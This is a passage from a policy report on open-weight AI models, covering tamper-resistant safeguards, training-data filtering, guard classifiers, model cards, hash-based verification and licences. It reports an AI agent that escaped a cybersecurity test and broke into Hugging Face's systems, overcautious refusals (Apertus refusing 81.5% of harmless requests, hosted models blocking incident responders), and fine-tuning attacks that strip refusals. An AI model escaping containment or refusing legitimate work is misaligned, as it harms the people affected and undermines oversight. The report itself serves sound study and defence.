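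An early anchoring method, TAR, looked promising in its developers' own tests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes fine-tuning a protected model on economics texts, which left its safeguard against hazardous biology and chemistry in place. Outside tests of such defences have been less kind. Casper and colleagues note that papers introducing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas the best result that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. (A step is one update to the weights.)

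One problem is that the developer has to finalise its defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three training settings, for 72 runs in all. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most aggressive runs on Llama 3.1, the defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

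One defence did resist attack on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But the defended model answered only 43% of general test questions correctly before any attack, against 66% for the undefended version. In some other runs the attack succeeded only by making the model less capable, a partial success for the defender. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once and used a single set of harmful examples, so the exact figures could shift, but the direction is hard to doubt because it was the same in all 72 runs.

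Hossain and colleagues found a similar drawback with TAR. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the protected model scored about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Only 8 percentage points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format. Against a much weaker attack, a carefully tuned defence cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. These methods can therefore stop a brief or clumsy attempt, but they are a poor basis for releasing a model that would be dangerous in the hands of someone more persistent.

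### Filtering the training data

The other approach is to keep the model from learning the subject by filtering its training data. Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, so a developer that later discovers a gap in its filter may have to repeat a long and expensive training run.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the best-known test. They wanted a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, and used a public set of related but fairly harmless questions to measure it. Their filter had two stages:

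- A list of key terms, which another language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents, picked out every training document containing at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
- A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the ones that the list had caught and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of documents there.

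When the filtered models had to judge possible answers one at a time, they did no better than chance on the hazardous questions. Their general abilities did not measurably decline. They also resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The Wikipedia result may matter more in practice, since far more people adapt models for innocent reasons than for harmful ones.

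Ten thousand steps is still not much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They hope that finding the text to train on will be a greater obstacle. The question set and documents they used cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That seems plausible for a lone amateur but much less so for a state laboratory, which may already have the documents. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

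#### Information supplied at run time

The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use the missing information, without any retraining, when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Many people now connect models to search tools, which can supply this kind of information.

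Adding circuit breaking to the filtered model helped because it interfered with the model's use of the supplied text. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

How much this matters depends on the task. The model adds little if a person could find the answer with a quick search. An abstract that contains the answer is about the easiest case for the model. Harder projects involve knowing what to look for and noticing when a source is wrong. Human experts are better at this than beginners, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, filtering would still hinder an attacker who has a search engine.

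#### Newer results

Most filters remove whole documents, including the harmless parts. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, which could take the sentences about disease out of a news story and leave its account of a war. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

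The experiments also tested the common worry that a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and still answered other questions normally. The model trained on filtered documents was worse at telling medical questions from other questions.

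In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text while repeatedly pushing them away from predicting medical text correctly. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced performance in other subjects, but the trade-off improved as the models got larger.

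*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) complicates all these comparisons. It proves that perfect filtering makes a model independent of the excluded data but does not determine how quickly the model will learn from new data. The researchers then rewrote some of the weights of a model from *Deep Ignorance* in an equivalent form. The model's output stayed the same and they removed no further data, yet it went from learning the hazardous subject faster than a filtered model to learning it more slowly. That result applies to particular runs and a particular amount of training, but it makes slow relearning weak evidence of ignorance, because the speed can depend on which of several equivalent forms the weights are written in.

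#### Where filtering does not help

Filtering training data works best for keeping out a broad body of technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, because a model can learn these without precise facts. Some models trained without toxic text have even been easier to manipulate. Results also depend on the details of the filter. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

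Hacking is a particularly difficult case because defenders and attackers study the same flaws. Filtering pretraining data would probably not have prevented the jump in GLM-5.3's hacking scores, because the jump came entirely from post-training. A developer worried about cyberattacks would have to restrict what it teaches the model in post-training, which would make its product a worse programming assistant.

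### Guard classifiers

Some developers publish a guard classifier with their model's weights. This separate filter estimates how likely a prompt or answer is to break a set of rules, and the deployer's software blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Because users can leave the classifier out, it does not limit what the published model can do.

A separate classifier has some advantages for an honest deployer. If a company fine-tunes the main model and accidentally weakens its refusals, the classifier still works as before. The company can also adjust the classifier to the setting, with strict rules for a homework helper and looser ones on malware for a security firm. Tse and colleagues consider it good practice to release a classifier with the weights, a technical report and test data.

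### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards also block people who have good reasons for their requests. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* identifies the agent as an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test.

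Hugging Face's security team wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions according to SC Media. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because records of an attack are full of malicious commands. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as quoted in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). It finished the investigation by running GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a suitable model vetted and ready before they need one.

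Both organisations have a stake in the story, since Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and OpenMined promotes technology for proving where data comes from, but the basic facts are the same across the accounts. The safeguards belonged to hosted services, where a provider could in principle check a customer's identity and make an exception. Nobody can make exceptions for individual users of a downloaded model, but those users can loosen the refusals themselves.

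Limits that are hard to remove also restrict legitimate users. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it contained knowledge of hacking and the team could run it as they liked. If Z.ai had managed to filter that knowledge out, the defenders would have had no quick way to restore it. Refusal training is easy to remove, both for attackers and for a hospital or security team with a legitimate need, while filtering is harder for either to undo.

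The damage can also spread to neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's models lost a little knowledge of biology along with medicine, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much material. A legitimate researcher can recover some of the missing knowledge by pasting papers into the prompt, but this works only because the model can still use information supplied there, a weakness that also helps attackers.

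### What a developer can claim

| Claim made at release | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The published model refuses most harmful requests | Yes, if the developer gives test results, and only for the unmodified model |
| The refusals will survive fine-tuning | No, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them |
| Unlearning has removed the dangerous knowledge | No; a low test score may only mean that the knowledge is hidden |
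| The model resists retraining for harm | Only up to the amount and kinds of training that someone has tested |
| The model did not learn a given technical field | Yes, if the developer filtered the data thoroughly and tested the result, including after fine-tuning |
| The model cannot help with that field | No, because a user can supply the information |
| The release includes protection against misuse | A guard classifier protects the services that install it |

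The statement "We filter our training data" is too vague to belong in the table. For Beam, it meant removing duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, while filters for individual harms were planned but not yet in place. Such filtering is worthwhile, but it would not keep a model from learning virology. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content without saying precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. A developer could provide all these details without publishing the hazardous documents.

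Claims about resistance to retraining need similar detail. Zloczower and colleagues recommend continuing the attack well past the first encouraging result, measuring the model's general ability along the way, and running the same attack on an undefended model. Without the undefended model for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether the defence worked or the attack was weak.

The largest gap in the case for filtering is that the main results of the three filtering experiments come from small models, with between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to compete even with other models of that size. A company releasing a model a hundred times larger would be extrapolating a long way. To check properly, it would have to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. Few companies would pay for that at full scale, but they could afford it for a series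 of smaller versions.

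## Documentation published with a release

Developers usually make their claims about safeguards and training data in the model card. The card does not restrict what anyone does with the model, but it is useful when it contains information that readers could not easily get from the released files, such as what went into the training data, how the developer tested the model and where the model fails. Most cards contain little of this. Even with a good card, readers have to trust that it describes the system they are using.

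### What a useful record contains

Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019, around the time Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) summarises both. The proposed card covers a model's purpose, training and performance, as well as ethical considerations and caveats. A datasheet explains a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. Hugging Face later made the model card the default front page for every model on its site, but left the section on bias, risks and limitations optional.

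For open weights, a useful record needs at least six entries.

| Entry | What the developer records | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and excluded uses | The tasks it had in mind and those it advises against | Rule out an unsuitable model early |
| Training sources | Named datasets, their versions, and what the filters removed | Look for private or hazardous material, and for test questions the model has already seen |
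| Parent models | Every model whose weights, answers or judgements shaped this one | Look for inherited faults |
| Tests and their protocols | The exact version, prompts, settings, grader and date, and whether safeguards were on | Repeat a test, or tell whether two scores are comparable |
| Known failures | Specific faults and what sets them off | Avoid them or test for them |
| Contact | An address where someone answers reports | Report a fault to people who can warn others |

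A parent model can be any model a developer drew on, even without copying its weights. The developer can train a new model on text the parent wrote, train it to imitate the parent's preferences, or use the parent to grade its answers. Each method can pass on behaviors, including when to refuse. A hospital that knows only which base model a developer started from may not know that the new model learned from a third company's system which medical questions to treat as dangerous.

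### The safety card

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a more demanding form that they call a safety card. It puts a model's origins ahead of its abilities, and observed behaviour ahead of general principles. Among other things, it has fields for:

- each upstream model, how it influenced this one and roughly what share of the training data came from it;
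- each stage of safety training, and whether people or another model provided the feedback;
- the model's responses to plain harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, with the size of the test set, the grader and the date;
- the least effort that got past the safeguards, and the method that worked best;
- known failures, subjects that nobody tested, and a contact for safety concerns.

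A card applies to one release only. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model is supposed to update or replace it.

This would be a clear improvement on the usual warning that a model "may generate harmful content", which gives readers nothing to check. But the form is weak on dangerous abilities. Benchmarks are optional, and its examples of subject-specific tests cover medicine, law and finance, self-harm and child safety. It has no dedicated field for how much the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack once someone has removed its refusals, which is probably the most important result for open weights. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss would have no obvious place in the form, and a developer could complete every field without reporting such results.

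The form is also long. Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, cost a lot and inform few people. They answer that people who read model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. They may be right about the readers, but their answer doesn't address the work of filling in the form. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) found that individuals had contributed about 88% of the 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. It also cites an internal Hugging Face study in which respondents found the risks section the longest and hardest to complete. A student who fine-tunes a small model over a weekend will probably tick boxes at random or leave them blank. It would be more realistic to expect the full card from developers with the staff to run the tests, and to ask everyone else for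 the parent model, the training data and any faults they have noticed.

Self-reporting is a harder problem, because a developer chooses what to disclose and benefits from looking careful. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms, which would help. They also argue that selective disclosure is harder when the card has to agree with the licence and use policy. That seems optimistic, because a developer can make all three documents consistent and still omit a bad test result.

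### What existing cards contain

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had what they call safety-specific fields, though only about a fifth referred to an acceptable use policy.

The audit measured safety content by searching each card for words associated with 12 categories of risk. The 75.2% appears to rest on the same search, which is not enough to show that three-quarters of popular models come with real safety information. The search found 256 cards with words from the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but that category's word list includes every form of "capability", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count. The information security list, which matched 288 cards, includes "capabilities" as well as "availability".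 The list for obscene and abusive content includes "synthetic", a word developers routinely use about training data.

Gao and colleagues measured how often a search of this kind returns false matches by searching model documents for ethics-related words and reading a sample of the results. On Hugging Face, 88 of 243 matching cards, or 36.2%, had no relevant content. Two words, "disclaimer" and "private", caused most of the errors. "Disclaimer" was common because Hugging Face staff had written many cards themselves and added a note saying that the model's developer had not written them. Dropping both words removed 46 false matches from the sample and only one real match.

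Their word list was different, so the 36.2% does not apply to the 2026 audit. Even an accurate keyword match shows only that the documentation mentions a topic. Many of the passages Gao and colleagues found were identical because developers had copied them from one another. Most described a risk briefly, and the little advice on reducing risks was rarely concrete enough to act on. A developer who reports one careful test in plain language can score lower on a keyword count than one who copies in a page of standard warnings.

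In their audit, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained. All 500 models were popular, so popular and obscure models may still differ. But a deployer choosing among well-known models should not take a high download count as a sign of thorough documentation. The developer's identity was a better guide. Cards from Meta and Google had many of the listed words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had relatively few.

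Chakraborti and colleagues used a stricter measure. Their software checked whether the relevant section of a card had been filled in, and discarded placeholder text such as "More information needed". By this measure, 15.9% of the 456,545 usable models had cards that described an evaluation, and only 2.2% had cards that described risks. The difference from 75.2% is partly due to the stricter method and partly due to the inclusion of many amateur projects that few people download. The study is also 19 months older.

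They then looked more closely at projects that had published their training data and enough other details to analyse. (The abstract gives 7,902 projects and the paper's tables give 7,092, so someone may have swapped two digits.) The odds that a project documented its risks were about two and a half times as high if it also reported an evaluation. Risk documentation was also more common among projects with larger teams, and somewhat more common among those with more likes. The link with likes is hard to reconcile with the 2026 audit, but it appeared in only one version of the statistical model.

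However, among 789 of these projects that had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran from May 2023 to June 2024, more accurate models were less likely to have documented risks. Each increase of one standard deviation in a model's score was associated with 53% lower odds of risk documentation, after adjusting for size, team and other factors. Companies were also less likely to document risks. Chakraborti and colleagues call the high performers less accountable. A plausible explanation is that the leaderboard rewarded accuracy and gave no credit for disclosing faults, so competitive developers spent their time preparing new submissions instead.

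The evidence for this is weaker than a sample of 789 models suggests, because only 8.7% of them, or about 69, documented any risks, and the leaderboard closed more than two years ago. The study also cannot show that competition caused the lack of risk documentation. Still, a platform could test the idea with little effort by showing on its leaderboard which models have a completed risk section.

### A fuller release: Apertus 1.5

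Apertus 1.5 is a pair of models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from a Swiss project led by two universities, ETH Zürich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. Its developers published much more than is usual. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights (behind a gated download), versions saved at each main stage of training, the training and evaluation code, and a list of every dataset with its version and licence. The project also published a charter of the principles it wants the models to follow and the method it used to train the smaller model on them, so someone who disagrees with a principle can change it and retrain.

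The account of the models' failures is unusually specific. Both models try to answer more than eight in ten short factual questions, and make something up on roughly six or seven in ten. Safety training made them overcautious. On a difficult set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training. The models also cannot reliably use software tools in their step-by-step "thinking" mode, which matters to a company planning to build an agent.

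The smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests and 31.5% of jailbreaks written by people. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' limited ability, rather than their training to behave well, is the main defence against malicious use. The team also removed the refusals from copies of each release candidate, tested those copies, and gave outside evaluators access to them. The safety card has no field for this kind of testing without safeguards.

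Reviewers tested by hand whether each candidate would help with weapons, child sexual abuse or other serious harms, and a bad result could have blocked the release. Xu and colleagues did not publish the review criteria because malicious users might find them useful, and they offer the review report on request. That is a sensible reason, but most readers cannot judge how strict the review was.

Early access helped make the record more accurate. A month before release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the models for practical faults. One firm, OnPrem.ai, traced a problem in which the larger model requested information from a software tool, kept writing and invented the tool's answer. The cause was a faulty configuration file, which the developers corrected before the release.

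Apertus also shows how hard it is to document parent models completely. The models sometimes name another company as their creator, especially in less widely used languages. The developers found no other company's identity in the later-stage training data. They suspect the cause is text written by other models, either in the web pages used for training or in worked solutions published by others. If a team that has listed every dataset cannot trace such an obvious trait, a developer training on recent web text should probably mark the parent-model entry as incomplete.

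Apertus comes from public institutions that have no product to protect. Commercial developers are unlikely to publish all their training data, but they could publish their own test protocols and lists of failures with little difficulty.

### Published prompts and running systems

Documentation can be thorough and still describe something other than what users get. Users of a hosted service, unlike people who download the weights, do not have the model's files. Two efforts at openness involving Elon Musk's companies show the problem.

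xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, began publishing its system prompts after a public failure. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X without authorisation, and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions. It was the second such incident that year. In February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an unapproved change had led Grok to censor sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, IT-Online reported. It did not explain how an unauthorised person had been able to make the change, as heise online noted in *Manipulation of the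 system prompt*.

In July Grok posted antisemitic replies. According to a copy of xAI's statement on the website *Groks instructies*, the company traced them to outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and ran upstream of the bot, separate from the language model. xAI also blamed a line of the prompt, which it quoted, containing an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the prompts published on GitHub, so anyone relying on those files would have missed it. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

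Publication did work in a smaller case that month. When users asked Grok for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt and published the change, so Willison (2025) could point readers to the new line, an instruction to Grok to base its responses on independent analysis. The public could read and discuss exactly what the company had done, but this depended on xAI choosing to update the files.

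X has had similar trouble with the code that selects posts for each user's "For You" feed. The company, then called Twitter, first published such code in 2023, including the weight its ranking formula gave to each kind of interaction. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that platforms change these weights often, so the list would stay useful only if the company kept it updated. In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new code and to do so again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026).

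The first release, on 20 January, left out the ranking numbers, which X said it had excluded for security reasons. The 2023 version had shown, for example, that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. The new release also lacked the trained model that now does most of the ranking, and any information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that the release gave a "pretense" of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit. Another researcher, who simulates social networks, had the code but not the model needed to run it. Both spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X also did not keep to its four-week schedule, which implied about five sets of changes by 15 May. The repository in which X (2026) announced an update that day had three in its history.

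X answered some of these criticisms in August 2026. It published the ranking numbers and filters, along with a ranker and scorer that outsiders can run, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. People who post regularly can also download a file of any labels X has put on their account or posts. These materials are much more useful for research. A user could compare the labels with what the published filters would predict, although both come from X. Outsiders still cannot directly confirm that the live site runs the published code with the published numbers.

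### Tying a document to a system

#### Hashes

The simplest remedy is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. If a developer puts the hash in the model card, anyone who downloads the model can confirm that they have the exact version the card describes. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured 3.3 seconds to hash a file of about one gigabyte. At that speed, all 1,508 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 would take about an hour and a quarter.

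A matching hash for the weights is not quite enough, because the software that loads them can change while the file stays the same. Dhekne's tool therefore records details of the software environment along with the hash, and compares both before it loads the model. Its optional authentication uses a secret key shared by the producer and the checker, which suits two teams in one company. A public release would need a digital signature that anyone can check. The developer should also publish hashes for the system prompt, the filters and the settings, since Grok's failures came from the material around the model.

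#### Checking a hosted model

Hashes are less useful for a hosted service. The provider can publish one, but users see only the model's answers and have no file to check it against.

Outsiders can try to recognise a model from its behaviour. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a test on Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on the service OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Three days later, the researchers concluded from its responses that it belonged to Z.ai's GLM-5 family. On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Much of the evidence came from the way the model divides text into tokens, which it shares with other GLM-5 models. The method identified the family but missed that GLM-5.3-Flash has an entirely new architecture. It could catch a provider that substitutes another company's model, but it would be much less reliable at detecting an undisclosed switch to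 a slightly different version of the same model.

Two stronger methods require the provider's cooperation. Both use the fact that a neural network computes its answer in steps, with each internal value depending on earlier values and on the weights.

In the first, the provider commits to a record of all those values. The user, or someone acting for them, picks a random path through the record and checks that the values along it fit the true weights. A provider that had run a different model would have to fake a record in which most paths still passed the check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that attempts to do this failed. Sampling takes much less computation than proving every step, but the assurance depends partly on those failed attacks and is weaker than a full mathematical proof.

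The second method uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider records the values that enter and leave each block of the network, together with their hashes. The client loads a chosen block into the trusted environment, recomputes it and compares the results with the provider's record. A substituted model or an invented answer should produce a mismatch.

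These methods verify the weights and the computation, which are only part of a service. xAI said that the fault behind Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 was independent of the underlying language model. If so, a user could have received one of those replies with a valid proof that the right model had written it.

#### Recording the tests

Protected hardware can also make a model card's test results more credible. The developer runs the tests inside the hardware, which signs a record containing the model's hash, the hashes of the test questions and the complete transcripts. The developer cannot later delete unfavorable answers or attach the scores to another version of the model. Such a record would have shown whether Z.ai repeated its hacking tests on GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

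Publishing test transcripts would not stop a developer from choosing easy tests, or from running them five times and publishing only the best result. To prevent selective reporting of runs, the developer would have to register each run before it starts. Transcripts of weapons tests are too dangerous to publish. The developer could instead publish a hash of each one and show the text only to auditors, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it.

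#### Weights in escrow

A developer that keeps its weights closed can place a copy with an independent custodian and commit to publishing them on a set date or when a condition is met. The condition could be that public models have become more capable than the closed one in every area of risk the developer tracks. Once the weights are public, anyone can check that their hash matches the one the developer announced at launch and rerun the recorded tests.

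The developer has to choose the date or condition in advance, or it could keep postponing an awkward disclosure. Because the check comes late, people may have relied on false test results for years. Until then the custodian holds weights that are well worth stealing, so escrow makes sense only if the custodian can protect them at least as well as the developer does. A condition tied to other public models also becomes easier to meet with each new release, as marginal-risk thresholds do.

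For a staged release of open weights, it would be enough for the developer to publish a hash of the weights when it announces the model, so that the public can check the weights against it once they are released.

### What documentation changes for its readers

A deployer, meaning a company or public body that builds a service on the model, has the most to gain from documentation because it has to choose among many models and cannot test them all. A helpdesk operator could learn from Apertus's documents that the model may refuse to answer customers' innocent questions, and a newspaper could learn not to rely on it for facts. Each can use a hash to confirm that the warnings apply to its own copy. The deployer still has to test the finished service, especially after fine-tuning, and documentation mainly helps it decide what to test first. A card with no test protocol or no contact suggests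 that the deployer will get little help when something goes wrong.

Researchers can learn more from a model's datasets, code and intermediate versions than from descriptions of them. With the datasets and filtering code, they can look for what a developer's filter missed, which is hard to do from a statement that the data was filtered. With versions from several stages of training, such as those provided for Apertus, they can look for the point at which an unsafe behaviour first appears. They can also check a developer's claims by rerunning its tests, provided the model card gives the prompts, settings and grader. Without those details, a different score might mean that the developer exaggerated or just that the researchers asked the questions differently.

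A malicious user can ignore every warning in a model card, and may find some of the contents helpful. Scores for hacking ability make it easier to choose a model. An attacker could use the safety card's fields for the most effective bypass method and the least effort it took to decide where to begin. Describing well-known methods adds little, because instructions for removing refusals are already public. A new method would help an attacker more, as would detailed criteria for judging whether a model gives useful help with a weapon. Developers can publish how often an attack succeeded and how much effort it took, and share the working details only with vetted testers. The Apertus team did roughly this when it published its jailbreak rates and withheld its weapons criteria.

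## Licences and acceptable use policies

A malicious user can ignore a licence as easily as a model card, but a licence may give the developer legal grounds to sue someone who breaks the terms or to ask a website to take the model down. Those grounds are doubtful for model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that developers may have no copyright in the weights they license. So far, developers have benefited more from terms aimed at large companies that resell their models than from terms meant to stop misuse by people they cannot observe.

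### What the terms say

The permissive licences MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change, share and sell a model for any purpose, and neither mentions weapons, fraud or surveillance. People who pass the model on must keep the copyright notices and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also grants permission to use relevant patents, but ends that permission for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent.

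A behavioural-use licence grants similar freedoms but adds a list of forbidden uses. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, forbids using its model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues studied a web tool that builds such licences from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025. They often chose clauses against disinformation but rarely ones about warfare, injury or death. McDuff and colleagues suspect that users thought a text generator was unlikely to cause those harms.

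Company licences often combine limits on conduct with terms that protect the developer's business. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. The policy forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, and the removal of safety measures. The licence's commercial terms require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. Anyone who uses Llama's output to train another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) had the same user threshold and also incorporated a use policy.

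These differences can affect ordinary businesses. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. Meta's policy prohibits this because it bans any use in operating critical infrastructure. The same supplier could use a model released under the MIT licence for this without asking permission.

### The main developers' terms in 2026

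Licences change from one version of a model to the next. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta, which used to write their own terms, have switched to Apache 2.0 for new open models, while several leading Chinese developers have made their licences more restrictive.

Google made the change with Gemma 4. Meta made it with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), lists the same licence. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, called it "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions", but noted that Meta had released only the weights and not the data or code (Saini, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Llama 4 remains under its old terms.

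Moonshot AI made its licence terms more restrictive between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 (Willison, 2026). Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used the MIT licence with an added requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. A year later, the Kimi K3 licence also required large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. The threshold for this agreement is $20 million in annual revenue, which the newsletter Interconnected calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

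| Models | Main terms | Limits on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own licence | Yes, in a policy that the licence incorporates |
| Gemma | Google's own terms for earlier versions; Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 | Yes for earlier versions; none in Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0; a custom licence for the largest Qwen3.8 | Alibaba has a separate usage policy |
| DeepSeek | Its own licence for V3; MIT for R1 | Yes for V3, including a military ban; none in MIT |
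| NVIDIA, maker of Nemotron | NVIDIA's own open model licence | Chae and colleagues class this licence as permissive |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own licence | The main restriction concerns reselling access |
| GLM-5.3 | Almost the MIT text, with one added condition | None beyond a security review for some large companies |

DeepSeek's licence for V3 prohibited military use. When the company simplified its terms, it released R1, a more capable reasoning model, under the MIT licence, which has no such prohibition. Many of the newer restrictions concern who may earn money from a model, though MiniMax's M3 licence has both a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses.

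### How many models carry use restrictions

Chae and colleagues found that, in January 2026, 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face (21.2%) included a reference to an acceptable use policy. Many more (425) had a stated licence, and 307 had a permissive one, including 223 under Apache 2.0.

The 21.2% excludes Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the sample, because neither their model cards nor their licences mention Alibaba's usage policy. Counting every model whose developer has published a policy somewhere would give about 40%. The lower figure is more useful, since a policy that downloaders never see is unlikely to guide or bind them.

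McDuff and colleagues examined about 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face in 2025. Almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those licences, 12.1% contained behavioural-use terms and 61.5% were ordinary open-source licences. Licences with behavioural-use terms covered under 5% of all the repositories, including those with no licence.

Earlier research by some of the same people found that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. If the two counts are comparable, the share has since fallen, although McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as still increasing. Both the 12.1% and the 21.2% predate Google and Meta's move to Apache 2.0, and many of the restricted licences were for those companies' earlier models.

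### How a written limit becomes binding

A developer that wants to enforce a limit on use generally has to establish six things:

1. **Notice.** The user had a fair chance to see the terms.
2. **Acceptance.** The user agreed to them, by clicking a button or doing something else that the law treats as agreement.
3. **A right to license.** The developer owns something that the user needs permission to use, or has a valid contract that does not depend on ownership.
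4. **Breach.** The user did something that the terms clearly forbid.
5. **Detection.** The developer can find out and prove it.
6. **Remedy.** A court or a hosting platform can do something useful about it.

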